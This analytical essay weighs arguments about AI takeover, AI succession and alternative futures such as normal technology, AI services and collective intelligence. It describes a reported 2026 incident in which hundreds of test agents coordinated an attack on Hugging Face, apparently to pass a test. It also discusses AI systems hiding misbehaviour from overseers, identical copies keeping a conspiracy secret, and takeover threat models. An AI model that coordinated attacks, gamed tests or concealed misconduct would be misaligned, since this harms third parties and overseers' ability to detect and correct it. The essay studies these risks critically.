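Copies of a model have the same abilities, but they need not work for the same side. If each copy wants only to finish the task its user gave it, copies working for rival companies would compete with each other. A large conspiracy would also be hard to hide. If each copy independently had a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plan away, a thousand copies would probably keep it secret, but 300 million would expose it about 300 times. However, identical copies may not act independently, because if one has a reason to stay silent, most of the others may have the same reason.

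In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI test agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The incident shows that AI systems with uneven abilities can coordinate on a large scale, but the agents were apparently trying to get passing scores on a test, a far more limited goal than taking control of a country.

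Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worries that future agents could operate secretly inside an AI company as it hands them more and more of its work, including developing new models. Governments and armed forces might then depend on those models. This route relies heavily on people trusting the systems. Nobody has a scale that runs from cheating on tests to taking over the world, so her percentage is better read as a sign of alarm than as a measurement.

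### Power stations and loyal machines

The copies would need computers and electricity, which people currently provide. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 1,000 watts, including cooling. Running 317 million copies would take about 32 million chips and 32 gigawatts, roughly the output of thirty large nuclear reactors. AI systems that attacked the people running the power plants would soon lose their power supply.

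Automated factories and power grids would make AI systems less dependent on people, but physical work is one of the things current AI does worst. The systems could also pay people to keep everything running. Carlsmith notes that AI systems might gain power mostly by peaceful means, such as selling useful goods and services. Dependence on people is therefore a greater obstacle to a violent takeover than to a gradual one.

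People would also have AI tools. Grace observes that an AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly any faster than an artist using the AI tools of late 2022. She thinks agents may keep an advantage in fast-changing situations but have much less of one in large, slow projects such as scientific research.

How much this helps depends on how many of the AI systems remain loyal. Suppose AI does 80% of the world's useful work, and each side's strength in a conflict is the share of that work it controls. Systems doing more than 62.5% of the AI's work would have to turn against people to outweigh humans and the loyal systems combined, since 62.5% of 80 is 50. If AI did only 55% of the world's work, that threshold would be about 91%. Using models from several developers might make them less likely to all turn at once.

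People may also find it hard to check whether their AI systems are loyal. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators of the July incident relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, because there was too much material for them to read themselves. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

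### If there is no scale of intelligence

Even if the critics are right that intelligence doesn't come in amounts and that nobody can rank AI systems and people overall, Karnofsky can still count the AI copies that do particular jobs. Carlsmith can still compare AI with the best people at each task, and Kulveit and colleagues can still compare the cost of human and machine work. So people could still lose control to AI systems that are worse than people at some things. To rule this out, the critics would need to show that people could use their remaining advantages to keep control.

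The objection is more serious for the claim that a takeover would be fast. Without an intelligence explosion, AI systems would have to wait for people to build data centres, automate factories and trust AI with important decisions. Some changes could still be sudden, because a company could run millions of copies of a model as soon as it finished training it. AI research could also still accelerate, since economists can measure its output without measuring intelligence. But a fast takeover would no longer follow simply from AI passing the human level.

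The outcome also becomes less certain. If an opponent were as far above us as we are above mice, we could expect to lose even without knowing how. If it were better than us at hacking but worse at running a factory, we would need to know much more about its resources, its allies and our defences to predict who would win. Carlsmith's probabilities suit this kind of argument better than a confident prediction of defeat.

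A single AI system would also be less likely to end up in charge. That would require one system, or one group of copies, to get far enough ahead of every rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This might still happen through a breakthrough in one crucial ability. But many AI systems could instead take control from people and keep competing with one another.

A slower takeover would give people more time to notice and correct problems. Carlsmith doubts that this would be enough, and compares the situation to climate change, which remains unsolved although scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. He also warns that more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will detect. Fewer incidents could therefore mean either that developers had fixed the problem or that their systems had learned to hide it.

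## Does higher intelligence make AI a rightful or likely successor?

Someone can expect AI to take over from humanity without wanting it to. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who expected a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule people permanently. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no alternative and feared extinction more. Other people both expect and welcome AI succession, and they often argue that AI's greater intelligence means it would win and would deserve to.

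### Sutton's forecast

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea of AI succession in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Its most prominent defender today is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. At an event in Singapore, Sutton called AI "the inevitable next step in the development of the universe", according to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*. He argued for succession in four steps in a September 2025 interview, Patel's *Richard Sutton*.

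1. Humanity has no unified government and no agreement about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans augmented with AI, is inevitable. His four steps support that conclusion only if each one is practically certain. If each had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 66%. The first step also doesn't show that nobody could prevent the rest. Governments that agreed about little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, though AI is far more profitable than those chemicals were.

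The fourth step is the weakest. It requires a ranking by intelligence and assumes that power goes to whoever ranks highest. Patel accepted all four steps in the interview, but in 2026 he argued that power comes mostly from authority and trust. Sutton's conclusion also covers succession by either AI or augmented humans. If augmented humans ended up in charge, his forecast would be correct even though AI systems had not replaced humans as the leading kind of agent.

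### What selection favours

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives a different reason to expect succession. He argues that natural selection acts on any systems that compete and vary, and that species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage. AI models vary, developers reuse successful designs in the next model, and companies run more copies of the models that sell.

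The systems that spread most under selection need not be the most intelligent. Suppose two models start with equal numbers of copies. The first is better at every task but expensive, so its copies increase by 20% a year. The second is cheap, and its copies double every year. After five years, the second model accounts for 93% of the copies. Intelligence helps a system spread only to the extent that it gets the system copied or brings it resources. In Hendrycks's argument, intelligence matters mainly later, as a reason people might be unable to regain control.

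"Selfish" has a technical meaning here too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's argument, applies the word to traits that expand AI systems' influence at human expense. An AI system that helps people build a more intelligent but less understandable successor counts as selfish, even if people asked for it and the system has no interest in its own survival.

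Being widely copied also doesn't put an AI in control. There are more than twenty billion chickens and well under half a million gorillas, because people breed chickens to eat. Those numbers don't give chickens any control. People likewise decide which AI models to copy, so they could select for obedience, as dog breeders did.

Hendrycks's conclusion therefore depends on who selects the AI systems and what they can see. If customers can't tell a model that makes few mistakes from one that hides them, both will sell equally well. Companies that choose the safer model could also lose out to competitors, which is how people lose control in the gradual disempowerment argument. These are good reasons to worry about succession, but they don't make it inevitable, because it still depends on our choices.

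### Would an intelligent successor last?

General intelligence might be bad for survival. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, without any general intelligence. He adds that larger-brained mammals face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young, and that brains don't appear among the traits that helped species through mass extinctions. He also describes an "existential risk paradox", in which general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that threatens the species that uses it, for example through nuclear war or engineered diseases. He thinks even a well-aligned AGI would inherit this problem.

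The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets one species against a whole group of species. Mammals as a group have lasted more than 200 million years, not far short of the 250 million that Klotz gives for crocodilians. He also picks some of the longest-lived groups and leaves out the far larger number that died out, a bias he acknowledges. The mass extinctions are weak evidence about whether general intelligence helps a species survive, because no species that had it was alive at the time. Klotz accepts that a sufficiently intelligent species might deflect an asteroid, but calls this speculative. Large-brained animals face extra risk because they breed slowly, a limit that doesn't apply to a program a company can copy in minutes.

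One of Klotz's own examples also counts against the paradox. He mentions that cyanobacteria put oxygen into the atmosphere. Some geologists think this oxygen destroyed a greenhouse gas that had kept the planet warm, which froze most of the Earth. If they are right, an organism with no brain came close to causing its own extinction.

Klotz's point about technology is still serious, because even a small risk of self-destruction adds up over time. A civilisation with a constant one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying itself each century would have an even chance of lasting about 69,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting as long as horseshoe crabs have, it would need to reduce that risk to about one in 6.5 million per century. AI successors might manage this by spreading to other planets, or they might fail sooner than we would. Klotz's argument offers little reassurance to people worried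 about takeover, because a system could replace us and then destroy itself. It is more of a problem for people who welcome AI succession as a way of making intelligence last.

### Reasons to welcome it

People who welcome succession value different things. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) quotes Moravec, who called future machines our progeny and "ourselves in more potent form". The appeal here is partly kinship and partly power.

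Sutton also suggests that we could choose to see AIs as our offspring, but his main reason is about design. He says the universe went from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now producing designed things. Parents can make intelligent children without understanding how intelligence works, whereas designers who understood it could change it in new ways and much faster. This reason depends more on understanding than on intelligence, and it doesn't fit current AI well. Developers don't know how the large networks they train do most of what they do, so in this respect the networks are more like children than designed machines.

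He adds that humanity's record is poor and that being here first doesn't entitle us to the future. Patel objected that kinship isn't enough, since Nazis were human too, and that a Russian who disliked the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering. Sutton agreed that change should be voluntary, but he had also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop the way one wants. If change has to be voluntary, people who don't want to be replaced may insist on a future in which they aren't.

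The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a "worthy successor". About 100 guests attended a symposium he held in San Francisco in 2025, according to a *Wired* report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. By his definition, a successor is worthy if its power and wisdom are so great that "you would gladly prefer that it (not humanity)" decide how life develops from then on. He has named consciousness and autopoiesis as two criteria, and by autopoiesis he means the ability to keep developing and to generate new kinds of experience. So he doesn't rely on intelligence alone, although he also writes of a being "above man as man is above rodents". His definition doesn't specify who "you" are, so Faggella might gladly prefer a successor that nearly everyone else would refuse.

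Elon Musk's version mentions only intelligence. In October 2026 he wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main software. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reports that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us. Musk didn't say in the post what would happen to people, or whether the superintelligence would be conscious.

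Musk once argued the other side. In 2015 Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly accused him of being "speciesist" for putting humans ahead of digital life. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them arguing at a party, described the exchange in his book *Life 3.0* (2017), and Musk has since told the story himself. This account of Page's view relies on other people's memories of the conversation, not on anything Page published.

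### Why would intelligence confer worth?

An argument from greater intelligence to replacement needs three premises.

1. Beings that are higher on some scale have greater moral worth.
2. AI systems will be higher on that scale than people.
3. Beings of greater worth may replace beings of lesser worth.

Hardly anyone accepts the first premise when it is applied to differences in intelligence among humans. Doctors don't give a scarce kidney to the patient with the higher IQ. A defender could answer that only a gap as large as the one between people and mice affects worth. But most of us would say that people matter more than mice because of what a human life contains, such as friendships and plans for the future, and not because people are better at solving problems.

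Another possibility is that intelligence matters only up to a threshold, so that any being able to reason and make choices has full moral status. This explains why a genius has no greater right to live than anyone else. For the same reason, a superintelligence would have no greater right to live than we do.

The charge of speciesism doesn't help the first premise either. The philosopher Peter Singer popularized the term, which means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Singer holds that a being has interests if it is sentient, meaning it can feel pleasure or pain. On this view, if an AI system can suffer, its suffering should count as much as similar suffering in a person, but a mouse's suffering should also count as much as similar suffering in a superintelligence. Singer does think killing is usually worse when the victim can plan for the future, but people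 can do this, which gives us a strong claim not to be killed.

### Heirs without consciousness

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, base their case for successors on human value. They argue that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value as sentient, conscious and rational beings, and that we should try to prevent our extinction. If climate change or an incurable virus made extinction likely anyway, they think we should build humanoid robots to preserve what is best in us. These robots would have to be at least sentient or rational. Lavazza and Vilaça would not choose succession while humanity could survive.

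The word "or" allows heirs that reason without feeling anything. Erler questions this in a commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024). He expects that few people would want extra years of life in a condition like sleepwalking, even if they gained encyclopaedic knowledge or extraordinary skill at chess. He also doubts that there would be much value in a world where unconscious systems kept advancing science and culture with nobody to notice.

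Some philosophers think that knowledge, virtue and satisfied desires can be good without any experience of them. On that view, an unconscious successor could still have a worthwhile existence. Erler doesn't rule this out, but he thinks the case for building successors would be much stronger if they were conscious. If he is right, the second premise needs evidence about consciousness. Intelligence might make a conscious life richer, but high scores on tests of ability can't show that a system is conscious.

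Erler also doubts that the insurance would work if AI itself caused the disaster. Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that a network of artificial successors might stop a rogue superintelligence, but a network able to do that could presumably have saved the humans too. They also suggest that the superintelligence might be an acceptable successor. Erler finds this unlikely, because in the standard scenarios the superintelligence is an unconscious tool pursuing a badly specified goal.

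### Does greater worth permit replacement?

Suppose AI systems would be conscious and have better lives than ours. If eight billion people have lives worth 10 units of welfare each, and eight billion AIs would have lives worth 20, replacing the people would raise the total from 80 billion to 160 billion, but letting both live would raise it to 240 billion. So even someone who cares only about total welfare has no reason to replace people unless there isn't room for both. Calculating these totals also requires a ratio scale of welfare that covers both people and machines, and nobody has one.

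A civilisation that can spread through the solar system would probably have room for us, because the Earth intercepts only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light. This weakens the justification for replacing us but doesn't make replacement less likely, since an AI system that cared nothing for people would have no reason to leave us even that small share.

If there really were room for only one group, the calculation would favour the AIs. It would also favour killing a country's unhappy people to make room for happier strangers, and most people would take that as a reason to reject it. People already alive have rights, and relationships that a better-off stranger can't take over. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought a human who agreed to help them would have misunderstood what morality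 requires, and that the right question to ask that person is whose side they are on.

An existing person might also become the successor. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) distinguishes people who want new AI systems to displace humanity from those who want to merge with machines or upload their own minds. Philosophers disagree about whether uploading would preserve the person, but if it did, it wouldn't wrong those who chose it. Torres objects that anyone who declined would probably not survive long, because the new beings would find them useless and in the way. Even if Torres is right about how these beings would behave, that is no reason to think their behavior would be justified.

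The same objections apply to arguments for succession that don't rank anyone by intelligence. One commenter on *Alignment and Succession* compares succession to replacing a forest with a better one, and says that replacing every human with a copy of an AI model the writer admires would not mean maximising intelligence or any other single measure. But the commenter wouldn't replace every forest, because variety has value. People, unlike trees, also have opinions about being replaced.

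### The great chain of being

For centuries, European thinkers ranked everything that exists in a single order, from God and the angels down through humans and animals to plants and stones. Historians call this the great chain of being. Versions of successionism that depend on intelligence revive its assumption that higher beings are better. Faggella puts his successor as far above us as we are above rodents. Tegmark's book divides life into three stages. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises them as organisms that can hardly learn, humans, who can learn but can't redesign their bodies, and machines that can redesign everything about themselves. The stages rank beings by how much they can change themselves, but they don't show that a being with more of this ability is worth more.

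However, the old chain of being ruled out succession. *The Naked Apocalypse* (Collapse of Industrial Civilization, 2025) explains that every possible kind of being had to exist forever, so no link could be lost. The highest creatures ranked above the others but could not make them unnecessary. Successionists who keep the ranking but drop this guarantee therefore have to justify replacement on other grounds.

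### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, attributes successionism partly to the comfort it offers. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, but they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing they are creating humanity's rightful heirs resolves this conflict and lets them see themselves as heroes. It can also ease the sadness of becoming obsolete and the fear of being on the wrong side of history.

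A commenter on *The Memetics of AI Successionism* replied that a similar story could explain why people fear AI, since it may be exciting to believe one knows a terrible secret. The objection is fair because people can hold a true belief for comforting reasons, so explaining why successionism appeals to people doesn't show whether it is right. Kulveit answered that questions about value are so hard that clever people can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position, and that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he discusses. This is a reason for suspicion, but having few supporters doesn't refute a view.

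His direct arguments are stronger. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so in practice replacement would require force or deception. He also accuses successionists of arguing that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treating this modest claim as support for whatever form is likely to happen if nobody intervenes. A wiser humanity might decide to hand over to successors after long reflection, but companies racing to release their next model would make that decision before anyone had worked out whether the successors could feel anything.

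## What other futures for humans and AI have been proposed?

Takeover and succession both end with AI systems in charge. Several writers expect AI to become far more capable without ending up in charge, and most of them start from a different idea of what intelligence is.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, even if it becomes much more advanced. Those technologies changed almost everything, but the changes took decades and people stayed in control. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI's capability from its power, and they see no coherent way to put different species on a single scale of intelligence. What people can do depends mainly on their knowledge and tools, so we are in a sense already superintelligent compared with early humans, whose brains were much like ours.

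Their forecast separates four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of that use through society. The later stages often require new habits, laws and ways of organising work, which a better model doesn't supply. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around production lines.

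Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly wherever mistakes are dangerous. They give the example of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing its predictions could partly reflect the judgment of doctors who had recognised the illness.

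Narayanan and Kapoor propose a future in which people and organisations keep most of the power. They prefer audits, automatic shut-offs, and permissions that give each system access only to what its task requires. They don't rely on a person approving every action, because that person would either approve actions without checking them or lose business to a less careful rival. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them.

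### Who sets the pace?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that this evidence comes from the most cautious adopters, whereas the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The article cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) instead cites an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two figures measure different things, and neither measures how often the chatbot's answer changed a patient's treatment.

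The AI Futures Project's scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis. Both views could therefore be right, Narayanan and Kapoor's about hospitals and most businesses, and the AI Futures Project's about what happens first inside a few powerful organisations.

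Narayanan and Kapoor answer that even AI systems that improve themselves would face external limits that a better design doesn't remove, such as the need to test a drug on patients or get permission to sell it. But they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

The two sides also disagree about how fast AI can learn from the real world. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades, partly because they can't safely crash millions of times. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It thinks the real limit is how much an AI system learns from each hour of driving, and that this can improve. That seems right for driving, but learning more from each hour would help less with a medicine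 whose side effects take ten years to appear, since even a perfect learner would have to wait for them.

The AI Futures Project accepts that audits and limited permissions are valuable for controlling AI that is close to the human level, but doubts they would work against a far more capable opponent. It compares the problem to espionage, where good computer security isn't enough if an employee is secretly working for the other side. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards are most convincing when the people and programs doing the checking are trustworthy.

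Their view is also hard to test by watching new models. The guide says that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of the view, because it is about AI's effects, not its capabilities. This is consistent, but it leaves fewer ways to find out that the view is wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor made two predictions about capability. Experiments have hardly tested the one about persuasion. The other was that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found that language models forecast better than the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters.

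Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI is no more intelligent than people acting with its help. This could remain true even if the people contributed nothing, because they can always copy the AI's answer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess a person can hardly do better than copy the AI. It would be more informative to test whether people using AI do better than the AI alone.

### What happened to programmers

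Programming is a good test of whether AI spreads slowly, because AI is unusually capable at it and few regulations stand in the way. Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* surveyed more than 300 software developers, most of whom had moved from writing code to instructing AI agents. One guessed that a task that used to take him a week now took two days.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, accept that the work has changed but argue that engineers are still needed. They divide the job into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something that works and that someone is accountable for. AI has mostly sped up the second of these. They cite a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases.

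Suppose developers write the same code eight times faster and everything else takes as long as before. A 30% rise in releases would then mean that writing code originally took about 26% of the time, within the range of 9% to 61% found in earlier studies. Even if the code appeared instantly, releases would rise by only about 36%. This estimate is rough, since agents may write longer programs.

The job figures mostly fit this account. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would have expected without AI. New York began asking companies that reported mass layoffs whether AI was involved. More than 160 companies filed reports in the first full year, and none said it was. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had said so, for layoffs affecting 46 of the roughly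 25,000 workers laid off in the state. Companies might have reasons not to admit AI's role, though surveys suggest that many prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

The 36% ceiling would disappear if AI also took over the deciding and checking. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will, because once AI can make a certain decision well, every company can use it, and people gain an advantage only by moving on to harder decisions. They also say today's AI is too unreliable for companies to skip the checking. If it became reliable, they think society could still use laws and shared norms to keep people accountable. This is more a recommendation than a forecast, and a company that could save money by skipping the checking would have a reason to lobby against such laws.

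*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether this future would be normal. Its writer understands Narayanan to expect AI to make most of the decisions that someone like Tim Cook, Apple's longtime chief executive, would make. When machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. The writer asks what people would move to if machines took over that work too.

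### Superintelligence as a set of services

The engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI systems together could surpass people at every task without any one system doing so. He called this *comprehensive AI services*. Each service would do a limited job with limited time and resources, such as translating a contract, designing a chip or checking the design for mistakes. Some services would develop new services, so AI research could speed up greatly without any system rewriting itself.

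Drexler separates the ability to learn from the ability to do a task, though people usually combine the two when they talk about intelligence. Another system can train a service to translate superbly, even if the service can't learn anything more once in use. The whole collection of services might meet Bostrom's definition of a collective superintelligence, but Drexler thinks people could direct it much as they direct an industry, by deciding which services to develop and what to use them for.

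In a 2023 essay, he extends this to large projects with what he calls the open agency model. Some AI systems propose plans, others criticise them, people choose between the plans, and systems with limited tasks carry them out, so no single system needs to have the whole project as its goal. Governments already build airports in roughly this way, with separate planners, inspectors and contractors.

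The usual objection to AI that only gives advice is that agents are more useful. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that such systems would lose to systems that act. A trading program that must wait for a person to approve each trade will be too slow, and a system that chooses its own experiments can learn more than one that takes whatever data people give it. Programming has fit Branwen's prediction so far, with agents replacing tools that only suggested code.

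This doesn't refute Drexler, because he allowed for agents that do limited tasks, and most coding agents still stop when they finish the job. But the limits are getting looser, and an agent that does a week's work makes many decisions that nobody reviews at the time. Limited services can also combine into a less limited system. If one service forecasts a shop's sales, another sets its prices, a third orders stock and a fourth arranges loans, together they pursue profit even if each does only what it was built to do. The shop's owner may be able to stop any one of them but have little idea what the combination will do next.

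### Intelligence as something groups have

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist, expects the internet to connect people and machines into a "global brain". In a 2012 reply to Chalmers's article on the intelligence explosion, he argues that intelligence is spread across people, their tools and their surroundings, rather than contained in individual humans or machines. On this view, a program shut in a computer couldn't become superintelligent just by thinking, because it would have to act on the world and learn from the results.

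In *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of *What Is Intelligence?* (Antikythera, 2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas treats AI as the latest in a short series of mergers that biologists call *major evolutionary transitions*. For example, simple cells combined into complex ones, and some insects formed colonies. In each case, small units that could once reproduce alone became parts of a larger one, divided the work, and gained new ways to store and transmit information. Agüera y Arcas adds farming, cities and the Industrial Revolution to the biologists' list. He describes intelligence largely as the ability to predict, and expects people and AI together to form more powerful predictors.

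Agüera y Arcas thinks that humanity is already collectively superintelligent and that individuals are only "smart-ish". When psychologists asked people to show where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, most got it wrong. Nobody needs to know how everything works if enough people each know a part. Language models learn from what all these people have written, so he regards them as a form of human intelligence, however much or little they resemble a single person. He therefore sees little point in arguing about when AI will become general or pass the human level.

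People worried about succession can take some comfort from evolution, since bacteria still exist long after complex cells appeared, and solitary insects still live alongside colonies. But organisms that join a larger unit often lose the ability to leave it. Agüera y Arcas argues that people have become similarly dependent on electricity. A nuclear explosion high above the United States could destroy most of its electronics. He thinks the country could have coped in 1924, when only half of households had electricity, but that today water, food and transport would fail and mass deaths would quickly follow.

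In 2026 Agüera y Arcas, the sociologist James Evans and the design theorist Benjamin Bratton applied this view to the intelligence explosion. They expect it to be plural and social, more like the growth of a city than of one enormous mind. To make such a society safe, they would rely more on institutions, such as rules and checks between systems, and less on training each system separately to behave well.

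Some experimental evidence suggests that groups have abilities of their own. Woolley and colleagues gave a variety of tasks to 699 people in small groups and reported in 2010 that one factor explained more than 40% of the differences in performance between groups, similar to the share the g factor explains among individuals. A group's score depended only weakly on its members' intelligence, and more on how evenly they took turns to speak and how well they read other people's emotions.

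Later studies disagreed. In 2017 Bates and Gupta found in three studies that members' IQs explained most of the differences between groups, and Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data and doubted that there was a general factor at all. In 2021 Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies covering more than 5,000 people. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted its performance better than its members' skill did. Some of this supporting evidence comes from the original team, and it's still unclear how much a good process can make up for weak members. We can also learn little about AI from these results, since thousands of copies of one model have far more in common than three strangers in a laboratory.

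For the takeover argument, the main problem with the collective view is that it leaves open who is in control. A city's people and machines together know more than any one resident, whether the city has a free press or is under occupation.

### Takahashi's branch points

In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023, first published in Japanese in 2018), Takahashi describes four long-run outcomes and asks what would decide between them. He defines decisive strategic advantage strictly, so that an agent has it only if it can effectively counter every possible move by its opponents.

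| Scenario | Outcome | What would lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | AI never works without human instructions | Engineers can't achieve human-like autonomy, or machines that could design it |
| Ecosystem | Many agents depend on one another, and nobody can switch them off | AI becomes autonomous, but its progress stops before any agent could dominate |
| Multipolar | Several agents hold power | One agent could dominate, but treaties or rivalry prevent it |
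| Singleton | One agent dominates | It overcomes or avoids every constraint |

The constraints are on autonomy, self-improvement, energy, physical equipment, advantage over rivals, and distance. The constraint on autonomy mainly separates the upper-bound scenario from the rest. Takahashi thinks physics allows a machine to match the brain, but he leaves open whether anyone can build one at a reasonable cost. Self-improvement may depend on whether engineers can divide an intelligent system into parts and improve each one separately. Doing so would greatly narrow the search for a better design.

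Energy looks like a weaker barrier. Erasing information uses a minimum amount of energy, which by Takahashi's estimates limits a computer to about 10¹⁸ calculations per joule. He estimates that the brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10¹⁵ per joule. A machine at the limit could therefore do about a thousand times as much as a brain on the same power, though ordinary chips are far from that limit. Developing new hardware may take longer than the energy limit alone would suggest, because engineers have to test new physical effects by experiment.

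The constraint on advantage over rivals matters more for the singleton scenario. Many prediction problems become exponentially harder as they grow. If predicting each further step of a rival's behaviour takes ten times as much computing, an agent with a thousand times its rival's computing power could predict only three steps further ahead. It would need an overwhelming lead to be sure of winning. But Takahashi allows that luck could give one agent a temporary lead, which it might use to make its position permanent before the others caught up.

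Distance limits how quickly an agent spread across the world can respond. Light takes about 67 milliseconds to travel halfway around the Earth, so sending a question that far and getting an answer takes at least 133 milliseconds. A person can react in roughly 100 milliseconds. The agent could respond faster by keeping copies of itself everywhere, but copies that lose contact must either wait for one another or risk acting on different information.

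These constraints make one all-powerful system less likely, but they do much less to protect people. Takahashi's argument about rivals assumes that the rivals have similar physical resources and that new technology eventually spreads to everyone. These assumptions might hold among AI systems but not between AI systems and people. If every AI system can see three steps ahead and people can see only one, the systems may keep each other in check and still outmanoeuvre people.

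Takahashi's ecosystem scenario doesn't require great intelligence, since the agents in it could be below, at or above the human level. People would be unable to shut them down because too much would depend on them, as it does on the internet and the power grid.

### Evidence that fits several futures

On one US Census question, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months. If the share kept rising by about four points every eight months, it would reach 80% in nearly ten years. If it followed the S-shaped curve that new technologies often follow, it would take about seven. Either pace is slow compared with forecasts of an intelligence explosion in 2027, but fast compared with the spread of electricity.

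The question also counts the firms that use AI without measuring how much they use it. A firm that uses AI to translate one email a month and a firm that has an AI agent do its accounts may both answer yes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Slow adoption by most firms fits the normal-technology view well, but it also fits a future in which a few AI companies race ahead of everyone else. Suppose these Census figures were 80% likely if change is slow and 60% likely if AI companies race ahead. Someone who began at 50% for each should move only to about 57% for slow change.

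Anthropic and OpenAI moved much of their own programming to agents. The AI Futures Project expected AI companies to adopt them quickly, but the change is also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, as long as people still decide what to build and take responsibility for the result. It fits Drexler's model of AI services if the agents' tasks stay limited, and the idea of collective intelligence if we count the engineers and agents as one system.

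The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is similarly hard to assign to one view. Hundreds of agents worked together in ways their developer hadn't intended, which is what we would expect if intelligence can emerge from groups and if AI ecosystems are unpredictable. People worried about takeover see the attack as a warning. Someone who considers AI a normal technology could call it a serious security failure of the kind that leads to better safeguards. For example, regulators introduced new rules for halting trades after the stock market crash of May 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

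Other evidence could better distinguish these views. If software releases began to rise nearly as fast as the amount of code, without more people checking the code, Narayanan and Kapoor's human bottleneck would be disappearing. If companies gave agents open-ended goals and let them run for months, Drexler's limits would no longer describe how people use AI. AI's progress on long software tasks has fallen behind the AI 2027 scenario, which is more direct evidence against that scenario's timing than the Census is.

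### Many systems and no human control

A balance of power protects only those who are part of it, so humans could still be at risk in a plural future, though people sometimes find it reassuring that no single machine would rule. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, European governments and other powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. No country dominated the others, but this did not protect the African governments, which had no seat.

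A combination of people and AI can leave most people out in the same way. Suppose a company has 10 directors and 10,000 AI agents, and the directors approve 200 proposals a day after reading each for a minute. The directors are legally in charge of this collective of people and machines, but the agents decide nearly everything. This could happen in Drexler's world of AI services or in Agüera y Arcas's merger of humans and AI. According to the gradual disempowerment argument, competition might bring it about.

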